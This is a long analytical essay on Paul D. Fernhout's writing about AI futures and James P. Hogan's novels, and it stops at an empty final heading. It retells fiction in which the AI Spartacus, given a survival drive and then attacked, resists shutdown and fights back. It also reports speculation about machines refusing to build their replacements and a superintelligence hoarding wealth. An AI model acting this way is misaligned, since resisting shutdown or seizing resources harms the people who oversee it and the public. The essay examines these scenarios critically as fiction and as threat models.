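# Paul D. Fernhout on James P. Hogan's science fiction as a model for AI futures

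## Who Fernhout and Hogan are, and how Fernhout came to worry about AI

Paul D. Fernhout is an American software developer who has written online since about 2000 on robotics, artificial intelligence and post-scarcity economics. Post-scarcity is a condition in which technology supplies most goods so cheaply that people need not compete for them. Fernhout repeatedly uses two science fiction novels by James P. Hogan as models of how people might handle, or mishandle, very capable machines.

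Hogan (1941–2010) was a British-born systems-design engineer who moved to the United States in 1977 and wrote full-time from 1979, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hogan, James P*. In *The Hogan interview, part 2* (2023), published by Grossberg, Hogan described 20 years as an electrical engineer and computer salesman, much of it spent talking to working scientists, and insisted that in real science fiction the story cannot work without the science. Critics have admired the science in his books more than the prose. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction condemns Hogan's later favourable comments about Holocaust denial.

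In Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), researchers give an experimental AI called Spartacus a drive to survive, then attack it aboard a space station to see how it responds. In *Voyage from Yesteryear* (1982), robots raise people in abundance on the planet Chiron. These people later meet an expedition from Earth, where the economy is still based on scarcity.

Fernhout studied psychology at Princeton with George Miller, one of the founders of cognitive psychology. According to a profile in The World Transformed, his undergraduate work on semantic networks (maps of how concepts relate) was one of several inspirations for WordNet, a widely used database of English words. Before he wrote about robots, he also managed a robotics laboratory at Princeton and, in 1986, spent nine months as a visitor at Hans Moravec's Mobile Robot Lab at Carnegie Mellon University.

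### The robot simulation

At North Carolina State University in the 1980s, Fernhout wrote a simulation of robots that could copy and repair themselves. The robots attacked one another. The World Transformed describes them as cannibals that Fernhout created by accident, and says the program was possibly the first of its kind. Fernhout called the robots "not very intelligent yet very vicious" in *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?* (2008), an essay he wrote around 1992 and later posted online.

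Fernhout presented the simulation at an AI conference in 1988 and told the audience that vicious robots were easy to make and that cooperative ones would be much harder. He had built only the vicious kind and suggested the cooperative kind on his last slide, so only the first claim was a result. Fernhout doesn't explain the difference in the essay. One plausible reason is that a robot that treats everything it meets as spare parts doesn't need to tell its own kind from scrap, while a cooperative robot needs to do that and much more. Although the simulation mattered a great deal to Fernhout, a single simulation without published rules or figures is weak evidence about robots in general.

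After the talk, someone patted Fernhout on the back and told him to keep up the good work. In his 1992 essay, Fernhout wrote that this person was from the Army, which was co-sponsoring the workshop. In The World Transformed's profile, from about two decades after the event, the person was from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Army is more likely, since the essay is closer to the event and more detailed, but in both versions the encouragement came from the American military. Fernhout took it as a sign that the military wanted killing machines, and he stopped working on the code and left the field that year. He began to consider a kinder reading only around 1992, that the person had meant the cooperative robots on the last slide. In the profile, he is still unsure.

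Fernhout remained interested in self-replication itself. In his 1988 graduate school plans, he described a lifetime goal of designing habitats that could build copies of themselves, and he quoted those plans in a series of Slashdot comments from about 2025 that opens with *Teachers are useful -- but at what?*. He imagined walled gardens with thousands of inhabitants, on land, underground, under the ocean or in space. Each would have a library with instructions for building another garden from what was inside its walls. The space version drew partly on the ideas of Gerard O'Neill, the physicist who popularised space colonies and whose physics class Fernhout took at Princeton. As Fernhout recalled in *The International Open Space Initiative* (2009), the first prototype was supposed to supply 95 percent of its own processed goods by mass, and its successors 98, 99, 99.5, 99.9 and finally 100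 percent. He allowed ten years and 10 million dollars.

### "Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?"

Moravec was writing the book *Mind Children* while Fernhout was at the laboratory. The title refers to intelligent machines, which Moravec saw as humanity's offspring and argued would succeed us. He drew a loose parallel with animal evolution. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he compared machinery without computers to single-celled organisms and the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. He expected a thousandfold rise in computing power within the decade to make reptile-like machines possible. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he looked ahead half a century to robots that learn as mammals do.

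A staff researcher at the laboratory told Fernhout that intelligent spacefaring robots would replace human beings in about fifty years. The researcher thought this was a good thing and was working hard to bring it about. Fernhout thought the researcher was skilled enough to have a chance of succeeding, and says the question of robots replacing people troubled him for six years.

Fernhout wanted his essay to deal with Moravec's central claim that humans can become obsolete, that our machines are our only children, and that we should welcome this. He began by setting aside easy objections he thought unproductive, such as that Moravec's ideas are science fiction or that they would take 5,000 or 500,000 years to come true.

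He had several reasons not to welcome it. Machines would face different problems of survival from ours, so they would not think or feel as we do, even if they carried part of us forward. They might be hostile. They might also be badly adapted in the long run and die out for unforeseen reasons. Fernhout worried most that a machine species would exterminate humanity and soon afterwards go extinct itself. He thought this scenario was a bit more likely because the Defense Department was a major funder of robotics, including Moravec's.

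Fernhout found a way out of this worry in biology, which he was studying as a graduate student in ecology and evolution at Stony Brook. The hydra is a freshwater animal about five millimetres long, with a ring of tentacles, two layers of cells and a simple net of nerves but no brain. Hydra have nevertheless existed for at least tens of millions of years. They multiply quickly when there is food and shrink when there is none, and a large brain might only handicap them, because it would consume energy and make reproduction harder. Fernhout concluded that intelligence is different from fitness to survive. If that is right, species don't sit on a single ladder with hydra at the bottom, people in the middle and machines at the top, and a cleverer species need not displace a simpler one. Machines would have little reason to spend great effort hunting down every hydra when they could be expanding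 into space.

Fernhout admitted that people are a harder case because they might compete with intelligent machines for more of the same niche. Some people, Moravec among them, would willingly be replaced if a machine preserved part of their consciousness. Fernhout expected the rest to resist, as people resist cultural assimilation, because "better" has meaning only within a culture, and hardly any culture considers its own extinction an improvement.

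He then imagined two futures. In the worst case, set in the year 10,000, humans live inside a vast machine civilisation as cockroaches live in cities. The machines keep human numbers down because people disrupt things, much as rats gnaw through telephone cables, but mostly they have more interesting things to do. In the best case, people build intelligent, self-copying space habitats that actively protect human and other life, under something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. Even then, some machines would evolve into rogues that pursue their own survival and reproduction. Humans would try to exterminate the rogues, fail, and then negotiate a compromise with them, as nations do with treaties. Fernhout pointed out that in both futures, humans end up surviving alongside machines with their own goals.

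The hydra's survival is a strong argument against the word "obsolete", but a much weaker one that people are safe. Hydra survive next to us because they are tiny, breed fast and use almost nothing we want, and none of that is true of humans. Fernhout's essay also includes a worse outcome than his stated worst case. A few pages earlier he fears extermination, and near the end he still expects that some machines "will exterminate people". Nations bargain when each has something the other wants or fears, but Fernhout doesn't say what humans would have to offer or threaten in treaty talks after losing a war against the rogues. He relies on space being big enough for everyone.

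### From runaway machines to human choices

Eight years later Fernhout described a more troubling possibility that requires no hostility. In December 2000 he posted *Is "bootstrapping" part of the problem?* to the mailing list of a colloquium on the ideas of the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart wanted organisations to bootstrap, or use each improvement in their abilities to speed up the next. Fernhout admired the project and asked what it was for. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had argued that technology advances exponentially, so the twenty-first century would see as much progress as 20,000 years at the then-current rate. Fernhout accepted this, thought the process was probably unstoppable, and concluded that the goal of greater ability needed an accompanying statement of human values.

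Fernhout compared the danger to big plants shading out small ones in a garden. A machine intelligence that ran on solar cells might do the same to people on the Earth's surface, without malice. He thought something similar was already happening, because he regarded large corporations and bureaucracies as machine intelligences, somewhat like ant colonies, that pursue their own growth. The people inside them have limited freedom, since anyone who steps too far outside a role loses that role. Such organisations draw the best minds and assets into profitable ventures while, by the figure he cited, 840 million people go hungry.

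The comparison is loose. A corporation depends on human beings at every step, and legislators can change the law under which it operates, so people can control it in ways that they might not be able to control an independent machine. But if organisations already behave like badly directed machines, it matters who builds AI and for what purpose, and there is reason to worry before any robot rebellion. Fernhout still believed that humanity could survive, given "a major directed effort".

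By the time Fernhout posted the 1992 essay to the OpenVirgle group in October 2008, he had since learned the term "singularity", a predicted period in which machine intelligence improves so fast that what follows is hard to foresee. He now expected people to be dealing with machines of at least human-level intelligence within fifty years, or even twenty, instead of thousands of years.

Bryan Bishop, another member of the group, took part in discussions among transhumanists, who want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. He called the essay "pretty weak", though not wrong. He thought the term "obsolete" was meaningless, and said that the extropians, an early transhumanist movement, had been working through these questions for decades and had explored far more extreme scenarios. He preferred Fernhout's later criticisms of Kurzweil.

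Fernhout conceded two points. He said the essay had basically considered only unaugmented humans and stand-alone machines, leaving out the continuum between them, which included enhanced and networked people. A few days later he agreed that obsolescence was not the most productive way to look at species in different or overlapping niches. He had chosen the word to be controversial, in keeping with the tone of *Mind Children*. He did not change his position on ecology. He said much of the transhumanist writing he had seen, which he admitted was not a lot, lacked a basic understanding of how evolution works, and he recommended the books of the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. To the example of the hydra he added the horseshoe crab, which is roughly half a billion years old and still thriving, though it is prone to getting stuck on its back.

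Bishop had the stronger argument about the word. The concession about augmented humans is a major one, because it removes the clean division between two species that the essay's futures depend on. The ecological point still stands, because Bishop's reply that others had imagined worse disasters doesn't show that they had understood evolution.

In The World Transformed's profile, Fernhout still regarded accidental malevolence as an important concern, but he had come to worry more about the values that determine which machines people build. Robots designed for war or cutthroat commerce seemed to him like dogs bred to bite. Dog breeders sometimes get bitten by accident, but breeding dogs to bite makes it much more likely. He therefore argued that society's path into a singularity might well affect its path out, an idea he repeated in the Slashdot comments of about 2025. There he called himself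 "a little more optimistic" than Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist known for warning that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, but only because he hoped that people, or AI, would change their thinking in time.

Hogan first appears at this later stage, in the profile, which credits *Voyage from Yesteryear* with awakening Fernhout to the choice between planning for scarcity and planning for abundance. Neither the 1992 essay nor the post of 2000 mentions Hogan. The post recommends a story by Theodore Sturgeon for inspiration, and the novels mentioned in the exchange with Bishop are Iain Banks's. Fernhout may well have had Hogan in mind in those years, but these texts do not show it. The simulation and the months at Moravec's laboratory are enough to explain Fernhout's early fear of robots.

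Fernhout's writings are scattered across the Engelbart list, the Virgle, OpenVirgle and Open Manufacturing groups, Slashdot and a personal website, and other people sometimes forwarded his posts between lists. He wrote long essays on economics and institutions, but no treatise on Hogan. He commented on the novels in short remarks, often in reply to somebody else, and usually mentioned Hogan along with several other names. Remarks that he repeated over many years are good evidence of a settled opinion but weaker evidence of a worked-out theory of AI, and combining them into one requires some inference.

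## The Two Faces of Tomorrow: testing an AI by attacking it

*The Two Faces of Tomorrow* is set in the mid-twenty-first century, when a computer network called TITAN runs much of daily life on Earth and the Moon. People describe a job, and the network plans the work and finds the equipment. Society has become too complicated to manage without TITAN, and according to the cover text on FictionDB, the network is starting to struggle too. Engineers have therefore installed HESPER (Heuristic Self-Programming Extendable Routine), software that lets TITAN learn and look for its own best solutions within limits.

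The story opens with an accident on the Moon. A survey crew wants a rocky hill removed to make way for an engineering project. Instead of using earth-moving machines, the obvious choice, TITAN destroys the hill by bombarding it with a mass driver, a launcher meant for throwing lunar ore into space. The crew narrowly escapes disaster. Raymond Dyer, the computer scientist in charge of HESPER research, explains dryly that any problem is easy if there are no constraints, and that one sure way to rid a cat of fleas is to throw the cat into an incinerator. Tani (2015) quotes this explanation with pleasure in *ビブリオ・トーク* ("Biblio Talk").

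Nobody had told TITAN to keep the crew safe, because a human contractor wouldn't need to be told. Dyer's laboratory is already working on this problem through FISE (Functional Integrations using Simulated Environment), a project that puts programs in a simulated world where they can learn the everyday knowledge that people pick up as children. Dyer assures a reporter, Laura Fenning, that everything is under control and that he expects no serious obstacles. The accident proves him wrong, and officials summon him to Washington.

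They could remove HESPER, replace it with something better, or give up on further AI. Removing it would be painful because people now rely on it and the network's tasks are getting harder. Dyer would like to install FISE, but he worries that a system that learns so freely might develop something like a survival instinct and turn on people who get in its way. Before he connects such a system to TITAN, he wants to know whether people could still control it, and he can't find out on Earth without risking the whole planet.

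### The experiment on Janus

Dyer remembers a space station where scientists did biological research because a leak from a laboratory on Earth would have been too dangerous, and he proposes testing AI in space for the same reason. The government chooses a nearly finished orbital city and manufacturing complex for about 5,000 people and names it Janus, after the Roman god with two faces. The name refers to the two possible results, which are that the researchers find a safe way to use AI or confirm that its development has to stop where it is. The fullest account of what follows is in a 2024 essay on Daily Kos, an American political site. According to the essay, the military takes command, partly for security and partly to prepare for the worst.

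Tani describes Janus as a super-simulator that contains a slice of human society. This is a big step up from FISE, whose simulated world can hold only what its programmers thought to put in it, because Janus has real people, machinery and accidents.

The AI that runs the station is named Spartacus, a darkly humorous reference to the gladiator who led a slave revolt. Dyer's team programs in a survival instinct from the start rather than waiting to see whether one emerges. Tani explains that this is meant to speed up the experiment. The programmers also give Spartacus everything a future world network would have, including repair drones, a factory that can make parts, and hardware that the drones can reach and upgrade.

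Before the crew leaves Earth, the team demonstrates these tools in a laboratory, where people try to disrupt the drones and Spartacus has to cope. Once everyone has moved to Janus, the researchers test whether Spartacus can run a city. It can, and the residents find life there rather pleasant. This strengthens Dyer's case for using AI and gives him more reason to find out what happens when it goes wrong.

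The researchers then begin to interfere with Spartacus to find out whether disruption can make it actively hostile. They reason that disruptions will happen sooner or later in the real world. Dark Horse's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, the publisher's description of a manga adaptation by Yukinobu Hoshino, calls the attacks a series of escalating tests. Spartacus perceives the world in a way that is alien to humans, and only slowly detects that something outside it is causing the trouble. It keeps trying to do its programmed work while people keep blocking it. Each side's response makes the other's worse, and people begin to die.

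The most important question is whether the crew can shut Spartacus down, and they can't. It extends itself faster than they expected, overwhelms them and strikes back. The researchers had assumed they would still know how to disable the machine when the time came. But a shutdown plan depends on knowing where a machine's power and processors are, and drones supplied by a factory can change both. The crew's last resort is to destroy the station. Even this may not be enough, since Dark Horse raises the possibility that Spartacus will attack Earth.

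The novel ends happily, though Daily Kos notes that it does so against nearly impossible odds. According to one Goodreads reader, humans must in the end learn to coexist with the computer, and Fernhout has called Spartacus a "by-chance benevolent AI". If the benevolence is a matter of chance, the experiment's result was discouraging despite the peaceful ending, because Dyer set out to learn whether people could control such a machine, and on Janus they could not.

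Readers have disagreed about whether the fight helps the argument. The reviewer in SFBook's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1999) liked the premise that real intelligence will probably bring self-awareness, which will probably bring a survival instinct, which could lead a machine to remove threats such as humans. But the reviewer complained that the book turns into a battle so quickly that it never answers whether an AI would be dangerous.

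The complaint is fair. Because the programmers install the survival instinct, Janus can't show whether one would have appeared by itself. And because people attack first, the machine's hostility is little evidence of how it would have treated people who left it alone. Janus can still test Dyer's narrower question of whether people could stop a machine that had already turned against them. Similarly, a car maker has to crash a car to learn whether the passengers would survive, even if most cars never crash. But one trial of one machine can't show how likely a machine is to turn against people.

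### Hogan on AI and common sense

Fernhout wrote that part of Hogan's inspiration for the novel came from talking to people such as Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and the AI laboratory at MIT. The connection is plausible, but it rests on Fernhout's word. *Classic James P. Hogan Interview* (Truesdale, 1993) shows that Hogan knew Minsky by the early 1990s. Hogan had described an idea for connecting people to virtual reality in a later novel, *Realtime Interrupt*, and Minsky exclaimed that it might just work. The interview doesn't discuss the origin of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*.

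Hogan said he started writing fiction because of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He loved its technical detail but couldn't make sense of the ending, and he complained about it until his colleagues at the Digital Equipment Corporation bet him that he couldn't write something better and get it published. The result was his first novel, *Inherit the Stars* (1977). *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* also favors problems with technical explanations, and even a murderous machine has understandable reasons for what it does.

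Hogan's most direct statement on AI is a nonfiction book, *Mind Matters*. Van Cleave (1998) found its predictions neither wildly optimistic nor wildly pessimistic, and particularly liked its discussion of how hard it is to program the common-sense meanings of English. Hogan also paraphrased Minsky's view that programmers can make machines use inconsistent or defective logic, and probably must if the machines are to be smart. Almost twenty years after the novel, Hogan was still interested in the problem behind the lunar accident, which is that a machine can reason perfectly from an instruction and still miss what the speaker meant.

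Hogan might have been wary of readers who treated his plots as plans. He told Truesdale that his first editor, Judy-Lynn del Rey, taught him that a novel is a story about people and their problems, whereas many writers treat it as a pulpit or a chance to design a utopia. He also joked about the "delusion" that science fiction writers know best how to solve the world's problems. When readers challenged him about an old book, he sometimes replied that the person who wrote it no longer existed.

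### What Fernhout took from the novel

Fernhout read the book in his teens, and his later comments are much more about the space station than about the battle. In November 2008 he started a discussion called *Influential fiction books related to open manufacturing?* on a mailing list for people who wanted to share designs for physical goods the way programmers share open-source code. He introduced the novel as a book about an intelligent computer that runs a space habitat with an automated manufacturing core, and wrote that it had been a "big inspiration" for his interest in self-replicating space habitats. He didn't mention the attacks, the deaths or the failed shutdown in the post.

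Fernhout noted that the characters spend a lot of time studying the computer's manufacturing designs to find out what the objects can do, or what the computer intends them for. He didn't develop the point, but this is a sensible kind of oversight. A machine could misreport its plans, but the things it builds have to obey physics, so an engineer can learn something from the parts. The weakness is that people have to understand a design before the factory finishes building it.

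Fernhout preferred Hogan to Iain Banks, whose far-future novels he had come to only recently, because Hogan's books had a near-future setting and "a lot of gritty technical detail", so he could imagine the events happening in his lifetime. He described his own hopes as, in some ways, a combination of the habitat from *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* and the social philosophy of *Voyage from Yesteryear*, and admitted that this made many of his ideas derivative. He added that he didn't agree with Hogan on everything.

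Fernhout took the habitat idea to NASA in September 2010, when he answered the agency's request for suggestions with *RFI, Game Changing Technology Development* (2010). He proposed that NASA coordinate a global effort to design habitats that duplicate themselves from sunlight and asteroid ore. He listed Hogan's novel among his inspirations, along with a NASA study of automated space missions and a 1920s book by the scientist J. D. Bernal, who imagined a hollow globe ten miles across, built mostly from asteroids or other space debris. Fernhout thought such habitats could eventually support quadrillions of people and could justify trillions of dollars of work.

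Daily Kos and Tani describe Janus as a station that maintains, upgrades and extends itself, but neither describes it building a second Janus. Fernhout was most interested in that kind of replication. He called the novel one of the best realistic visions of self-replicating habitats he had seen, and his project OSCOMAK, the Open Source Community on Manufacturing Knowledge, was meant to make them possible. It would collect instructions for making things in a free, shared format, so that engineers could work out which tools and materials a settlement would need to make everything else. When Patrick Anderson, another member of the list, asked why people couldn't do this on Earth, Fernhout replied that they could, and that better recycling and small-scale manufacturing would help in both places. He added that space offered much more room and fewer environmental consequences.

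A more practical objection had come up that July in *Funding open manufacturing standards to promote space habitats* (2010), where Thomas Fledrich pointed out that drawings aren't hardware, and that tools, materials and test sites cost more than volunteers could raise. Fernhout answered that people could do more and more of the testing in simulation. He was confident that if they put a trillion hours into designing a "seed" that could grow into a habitat, a billionaire or a government would pay a billion dollars, or even ten, to launch and build it.

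A trillion hours of work would take a million full-time volunteers 500 years, at 2,000 hours a year each. Hogan's characters don't face this problem, because Spartacus produces designs itself. Fernhout wanted the station but planned to have people do the designing. A possible reason appears in a different discussion, *The Singularity is here* (2009), where he recalled that after the robot simulation he had turned to tools that augment people, since these at least amplify human values, "warts and all", while nobody knows what values a company's AI might have. He didn't connect this choice to the novel, but it removes the most dangerous part of Janus, along with the part that made its factory so productive.

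Bryan Bishop criticised Fernhout's 1992 essay in October 2008. Two months later, in *NASA gathering synergy-driven Moon colonization ideas* (2008), he suggested that the group write to NASA about open-source Moon settlement and cite both OSCOMAK and Hogan's stories. Fernhout liked the general idea but doubted that a grant would help, because only certain universities could apply and he feared that money would cause fights within the group. He suggested starting with a community site and manufacturing data for a lunar mission, which people could test first in simulation and then in the real world. In *Google April Fools for 2018 and reflections on AI* (2018), he again named the novel as an inspiration for self-replicating habitats and said he had made "very little progress" on them.

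There is much less evidence that Fernhout used the novel as a warning. The clearest comes from the 2009 discussion, which began with a Google April Fools' joke about an AI called CADIE. Fernhout mentioned an argument that very intelligent machines might refuse to help build their own replacements, then recommended *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* as a related novel. He wrote that it had stimulated his interest in habitats "as well as my concerns about the development of AI". If he remembered correctly, the book worried him before he had programmed any vicious robots or visited Moravec's laboratory. But he was writing about thirty years later and didn't say which part of the story had worried him.

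Later in the same discussion he asked whether people want the first escaped AI to decide their future, given that it might be "born in chains" to people who are always ready to tinker with it or pull its plug. He thought it would be better to design an AI as a friend or collaborator with a sense of humour. This sounds very much like a criticism of the Janus experiment, but Fernhout was talking about AI in general and didn't mention Spartacus at that point, so the connection is an inference.

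Fernhout wrote the least about the hope that people and machines might cooperate after a conflict. It appears mainly in the phrase "by-chance benevolent AI" in his 2018 post. He listed Spartacus among the AIs that people could hope for, next to the Stryx of the *EarthCent Ambassador* novels, whose makers built them to defend against a rogue AI. He didn't describe how peace comes about on Janus or propose it as a method, and "by chance" suggests that nobody should count on it. Writing while Google employees were protesting against the company's work for the Pentagon, he warned that people who create AIs from an urge to beat the competition may be unhappy with the result. He repeated his earlier point about machines built to do harm, but added that systems that seem benevolent can do harm too.

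### Other readers, other lessons

The Daily Kos essay reflects the same distrust of competition as Fernhout's posts but draws a different lesson from the novel. It begins with Asimov's laws of robotics and the problem of how a robot would know what counts as a human being, an injury or a legitimate order. Writing a rule isn't enough to settle such questions, so the essay favors Dyer's solution of testing the system in isolation before the world depends on it. It also stresses that in Hogan's future the government doesn't leave the problem to market forces, whereas today's companies are rushing to make money. Fernhout was more concerned with why people build an AI. He distrusted military work on AI, but in these posts he doesn't comment on the military running Janus.

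The essay makes a good argument for isolating the AI, but the plot also shows the limits of isolation. Janus protects Earth only as long as Spartacus stays on the station, and it doesn't protect the people on board.

Tani read the novel as a scientist. He had joined the electronics company NEC in 1988 and worked on language processing and security before moving into technology strategy. He wrote his appreciation for the journal of the Information Processing Society of Japan. He had found the novel at university, when he felt that theoretical researchers were powerless against political authority, and its message that theory could change the world for the better gave him the energy to return to research. He admired how Dyer designs the experiment, including the decision to get results sooner by giving the machine a survival instinct and attacking it, and he recommended the book to young computer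 scientists.

Tani admired features close to those Fernhout objected to when he wrote about AIs "born in chains". Tani sees the attacks as a clever way to learn quickly about a danger that might otherwise appear only after TITAN had come to depend on the new system. Fernhout's remarks suggest that people who treat an AI as a prisoner may end up with the hostile relationship they prepared for. Hogan's plot partly supports both views, since the attacks reveal that the shutdown plan doesn't work but also start the war.

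## Voyage from Yesteryear: abundance in the hands of people used to scarcity

Hogan published *Voyage from Yesteryear* three years after *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, in which the danger comes from a machine. In the later novel, the machines work well, and people are dangerous because they haven't adjusted to what machines can give them.

The story begins in a near future of high international tension, when an automated probe leaves for a habitable planet at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. According to Noggle's blog review *Book Report* (2018), the planners decide at the last minute to include the means to create human children, so that humanity can survive a catastrophe on Earth. On arrival, the probe's robots build homes and factories, then produce and raise the first generation. These people, the Chironians, grow up without parents or inherited institutions. They also grow up without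 shortages, because robots do the work and fusion supplies the energy.

Meanwhile, Earth goes through a major war. America recovers first and sends the *Mayflower II*, a huge ship with its own hierarchy and army, on a twenty-year journey to Chiron. An Asian expedition follows four years behind, and the Americans want the Chironians as allies against it. One reader on LibraryThing's *Voyage from Yesteryear* page calls the society aboard the *Mayflower II* a "neo-fascist dystopia".

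The Chironians have no money and no central authority. Possessions mean little when anyone can have them, so people seek the respect of their peers, which they earn by being good at something. This makes Chiron very hard to conquer. An occupying power usually works through local officials and controls people by paying them or threatening their livelihoods, but Chiron has no president to sign a surrender and no wages to withhold. The expedition's settlers also discover that they can live comfortably without taking orders. Many defect, leaving its leaders with fewer people to command.

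Hogan told Strange Horizons, an online science fiction magazine, that readers in communist Eastern Europe had liked this "Gandhiesque" formula for bringing down a regime that has all the guns. A Polish magazine had serialised the novel in the 1980s. Hogan joked that the United States had spent trillions on weapons, while his own bill for toppling the Soviet empire was $8.43, which was what inflation had left in his Polish royalty account. Fernhout retold the story in the Slashdot comments that open with *Teachers are useful -- but at what?*, and wrote that, by Hogan's account, the book had contributed to labour movements and the fall of the Iron Curtain. Its contribution can't have been large, since Solidarity, the Polish trade union movement, began in 1980, two years before the novel came out.

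The comparison with Gandhi also leaves out the Chironians' weapons. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Chiron defeats Earth's attempt to regain control "effortlessly", with the help of wise robots and hidden weapons. Another LibraryThing reader points out that the robots let the children they raise kill anyone who tries to force their views on others. The Chironians welcome almost everybody, but they can be patient because they could also win a fight.

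### A question about Northern Ireland

Hogan traced the novel to a conversation with friends in a pub about how to end the violence in Northern Ireland. He told Grossberg in *The Hogan interview, part 3* that adults there taught hatred to children, who had become terrorists by their teens. He and his friends thought the violence would continue unless someone could separate the children from the adults for at least a generation. A writer, Hogan said, then starts to wonder what such a society would be like. He placed the conversation in the 1980s but also years before he left England, and since he moved to the United States in 1977, it must have taken place earlier than he remembered.

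Hogan was therefore originally asking what adults pass on to children. Robots are useful in this thought experiment because they can feed and teach the children without teaching them the old hatreds. Fernhout was more interested in the abundance that the robots also provide.

### Fernhout's argument about scarcity

In a set of written answers about the coming transformation of society, Fernhout said that *Voyage from Yesteryear* and Hogan's other books had "inspired and informed much of my own work" on moving to an abundance-oriented economy. He contrasts scarcity-minded people, who plan on the assumption that there is too little to go round, with abundance-minded people, who assume that there can be enough. In his Slashdot signature, he describes the century's biggest challenge as "technologies of abundance in the hands of those still thinking in terms of scarcity". He credits the idea to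 many writers, including Hogan, Albert Einstein, Buckminster Fuller and Ursula K. Le Guin.

Fernhout illustrates the irony with two thirsty people who have just discovered one of the Great Lakes and try to drown each other in it because they fear there isn't enough water. He thinks nations behave the same way. They build nuclear missiles to fight over oil fields when they could use similar skills to build power plants, and they might engineer plagues to fight over farmland when biotechnology could grow enough food for everyone.

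The example is memorable, but it takes the most disputed premise for granted. A Great Lake clearly holds enough water for two people, but it is much less obvious that the world has enough energy, land and medical care for everyone. Even a plentiful resource can be in the wrong place or under somebody else's control. Hogan shared Fernhout's premise, saying in 2002 that people already knew how to feed, educate and look after everyone on Earth. He dismissed the supposed energy crisis as a needless political creation.

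Fernhout draws partly on his family's history to explain why fear outlasts shortage. In *A rant on financial obesity and Project Virgle & an ironic disclosure* (2008), he wrote that his mother had suffered through the German occupation of the Netherlands, where relatives starved. She later moved to the United States, where food was abundant, but she hoarded it for decades and became obese. He used "financial obesity" for the similar problem of people accumulating money far beyond any need. He also quoted Iain Banks's saying "Money is a sign of poverty", meaning that a society needs money only while goods are scarce. According to The World Transformed, Hogan's stories also awakened Fernhout to this problem.

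When Fernhout first read the novel, he thought it absurd that the scarcity-minded settlers would cling to their ideology for so long after seeing what Chiron offered. About three decades later, he found this portrayal all too prescient. His mother's experience makes it easier to believe, since living among plenty did not cure her fear of hunger. But people with wealth or rank may defend the old system because they would lose from the change, and they would be much harder to persuade than people acting out of habit.

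### From scarcity to AI

Fernhout applies the contrast to AI. In his view, scarcity-minded people make military robots to force others to work like factory robots, when they could just make factory robots. They also make "sociopathic financial AIs" to corner markets, when they could make compassionate AIs and ask them how to get beyond greed and the fear of poverty.

Fernhout argues that technology amplifies whatever values direct it. He thinks machines will probably outgrow their makers' purposes but will still develop from their makers' values and assumptions, so the path into a singularity may affect the path out. He accepts that better technology will make social problems easier to solve, but warns against waiting for it, because people may have committed themselves to a bad direction by then.

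Fernhout thinks this could end badly even if the AI weren't malicious. It could be rational and amoral and judge people by their own ethical standards. He mentions reports that American drones killed three children in Pakistan at the start of Barack Obama's presidency, and asks what a sociopathic AI would do if people already did such things with robots. People ordered those strikes, so the example is better evidence about human values than about what machines would learn from them.

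The argument is strongest while people remain in control, because a ruthless owner can do more harm with a capable machine than without one, whatever the machine is like. The further claim is that a machine built for ruthless work will stay ruthless after it escapes its owner. That depends on how training in one task affects behaviour elsewhere, which Hogan's plot can't settle.

In January 2025, Fernhout seems to have worried more about what people do with AI than about AI itself. A comment on Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, a discussion of an 1863 letter in which Samuel Butler warned that machines would come to dominate people, says that near-term AI doom may be overrated compared with the damage people are already doing with more limited AI in an economy that concentrates wealth. The comment's heading is the subtitle of Fernhout's essay *Beyond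 a Jobless Recovery*, and another comment in the discussion recalls a stay at Moravec's laboratory around 1986, so both are very probably his.

Another comment in the discussion calls fears of out-of-control AI a distraction for now. It says economic problems come first for "the next decade or two", but AI doom may matter more in the decades after that. Fernhout probably wrote this comment too, since it calls for a "post-scarcity mindshift", which is close to a phrase in his earlier answers, but the attribution is less certain.

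By late 2025, Fernhout had combined the dangers of economic harm and an AI takeover in one scenario. He imagined a superintelligence that registers itself as a corporation and hoards money until everyone else is bankrupt. It wouldn't need to attack anyone, because people would starve near full grain silos, as he said they had during the Great Depression. The scenario doesn't fit neatly into the timetable from January, since both harms happen at once.

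He also described a version that requires only greedy people. A company persuades investors to pay for an enormous data centre, secretly uses it to corner part of the stock market during a supposed testing phase, and then buys out the investors, followed by its competitors. Fernhout thought people using AI for financial schemes like this were a more likely near-term danger than an AI plotting to take over the world. He had no evidence that any company planned this, and joked that he might have been reading too many books about supervillains. Training large models is an ordinary reason for companies to put huge numbers of chips in one place. In the precedent he cited, Chinese stock exchanges intervened, punishing at least 42 accounts over algorithmic trading.

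He also objected more generally that if competing companies create AIs as slaves, the slaves will either revolt or obey their master, who won't be the customer. Making AI obedient would solve only half of this problem, because someone would still have to decide whom it obeys. Fernhout still had reservations about Moravec's vision of machine successors, but he now called *Mind Children* far more hopeful than the future he expected from companies competing to maximize profit.

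### The remedies

Fernhout proposed a basic income of $2,000 a month for everyone, and free software to help citizens analyse complex issues together and explore other kinds of economy. He wanted more local production, using 3D printers that could print solar panels, gardening robots and recycling machines. He also wanted shorter copyrights, fewer patents and a public network for giving away surplus goods.

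He wanted to shift American military spending towards what he calls intrinsic security, which comes from building systems that are hard to disrupt rather than guarding fragile ones by force. For example, a town that runs on its own solar panels doesn't need an army to protect its oil supply. He paired this with mutual security, which means seeking safety by making others safe too instead of overpowering them. For this he recommended Morton Deutsch's work on conflict resolution.

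Fernhout believed these measures would help most by changing how people think, since many can't imagine a different world until it is "staring them in the face". Hogan's settlers change their minds in much the same way.

Fernhout's proposed basic income shows how far the real world was from Chiron. He wanted it everywhere, which would have cost about 168 trillion dollars a year for the roughly seven billion people alive at the time, more than twice the output of the world economy. For Americans alone, it would have cost about half of national output. A transfer redistributes purchasing power without using it up, and automation could increase output a great deal. But it isn't obvious that people arguing over sums like these are fighting over something that is already abundant.

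### Whose utopia?

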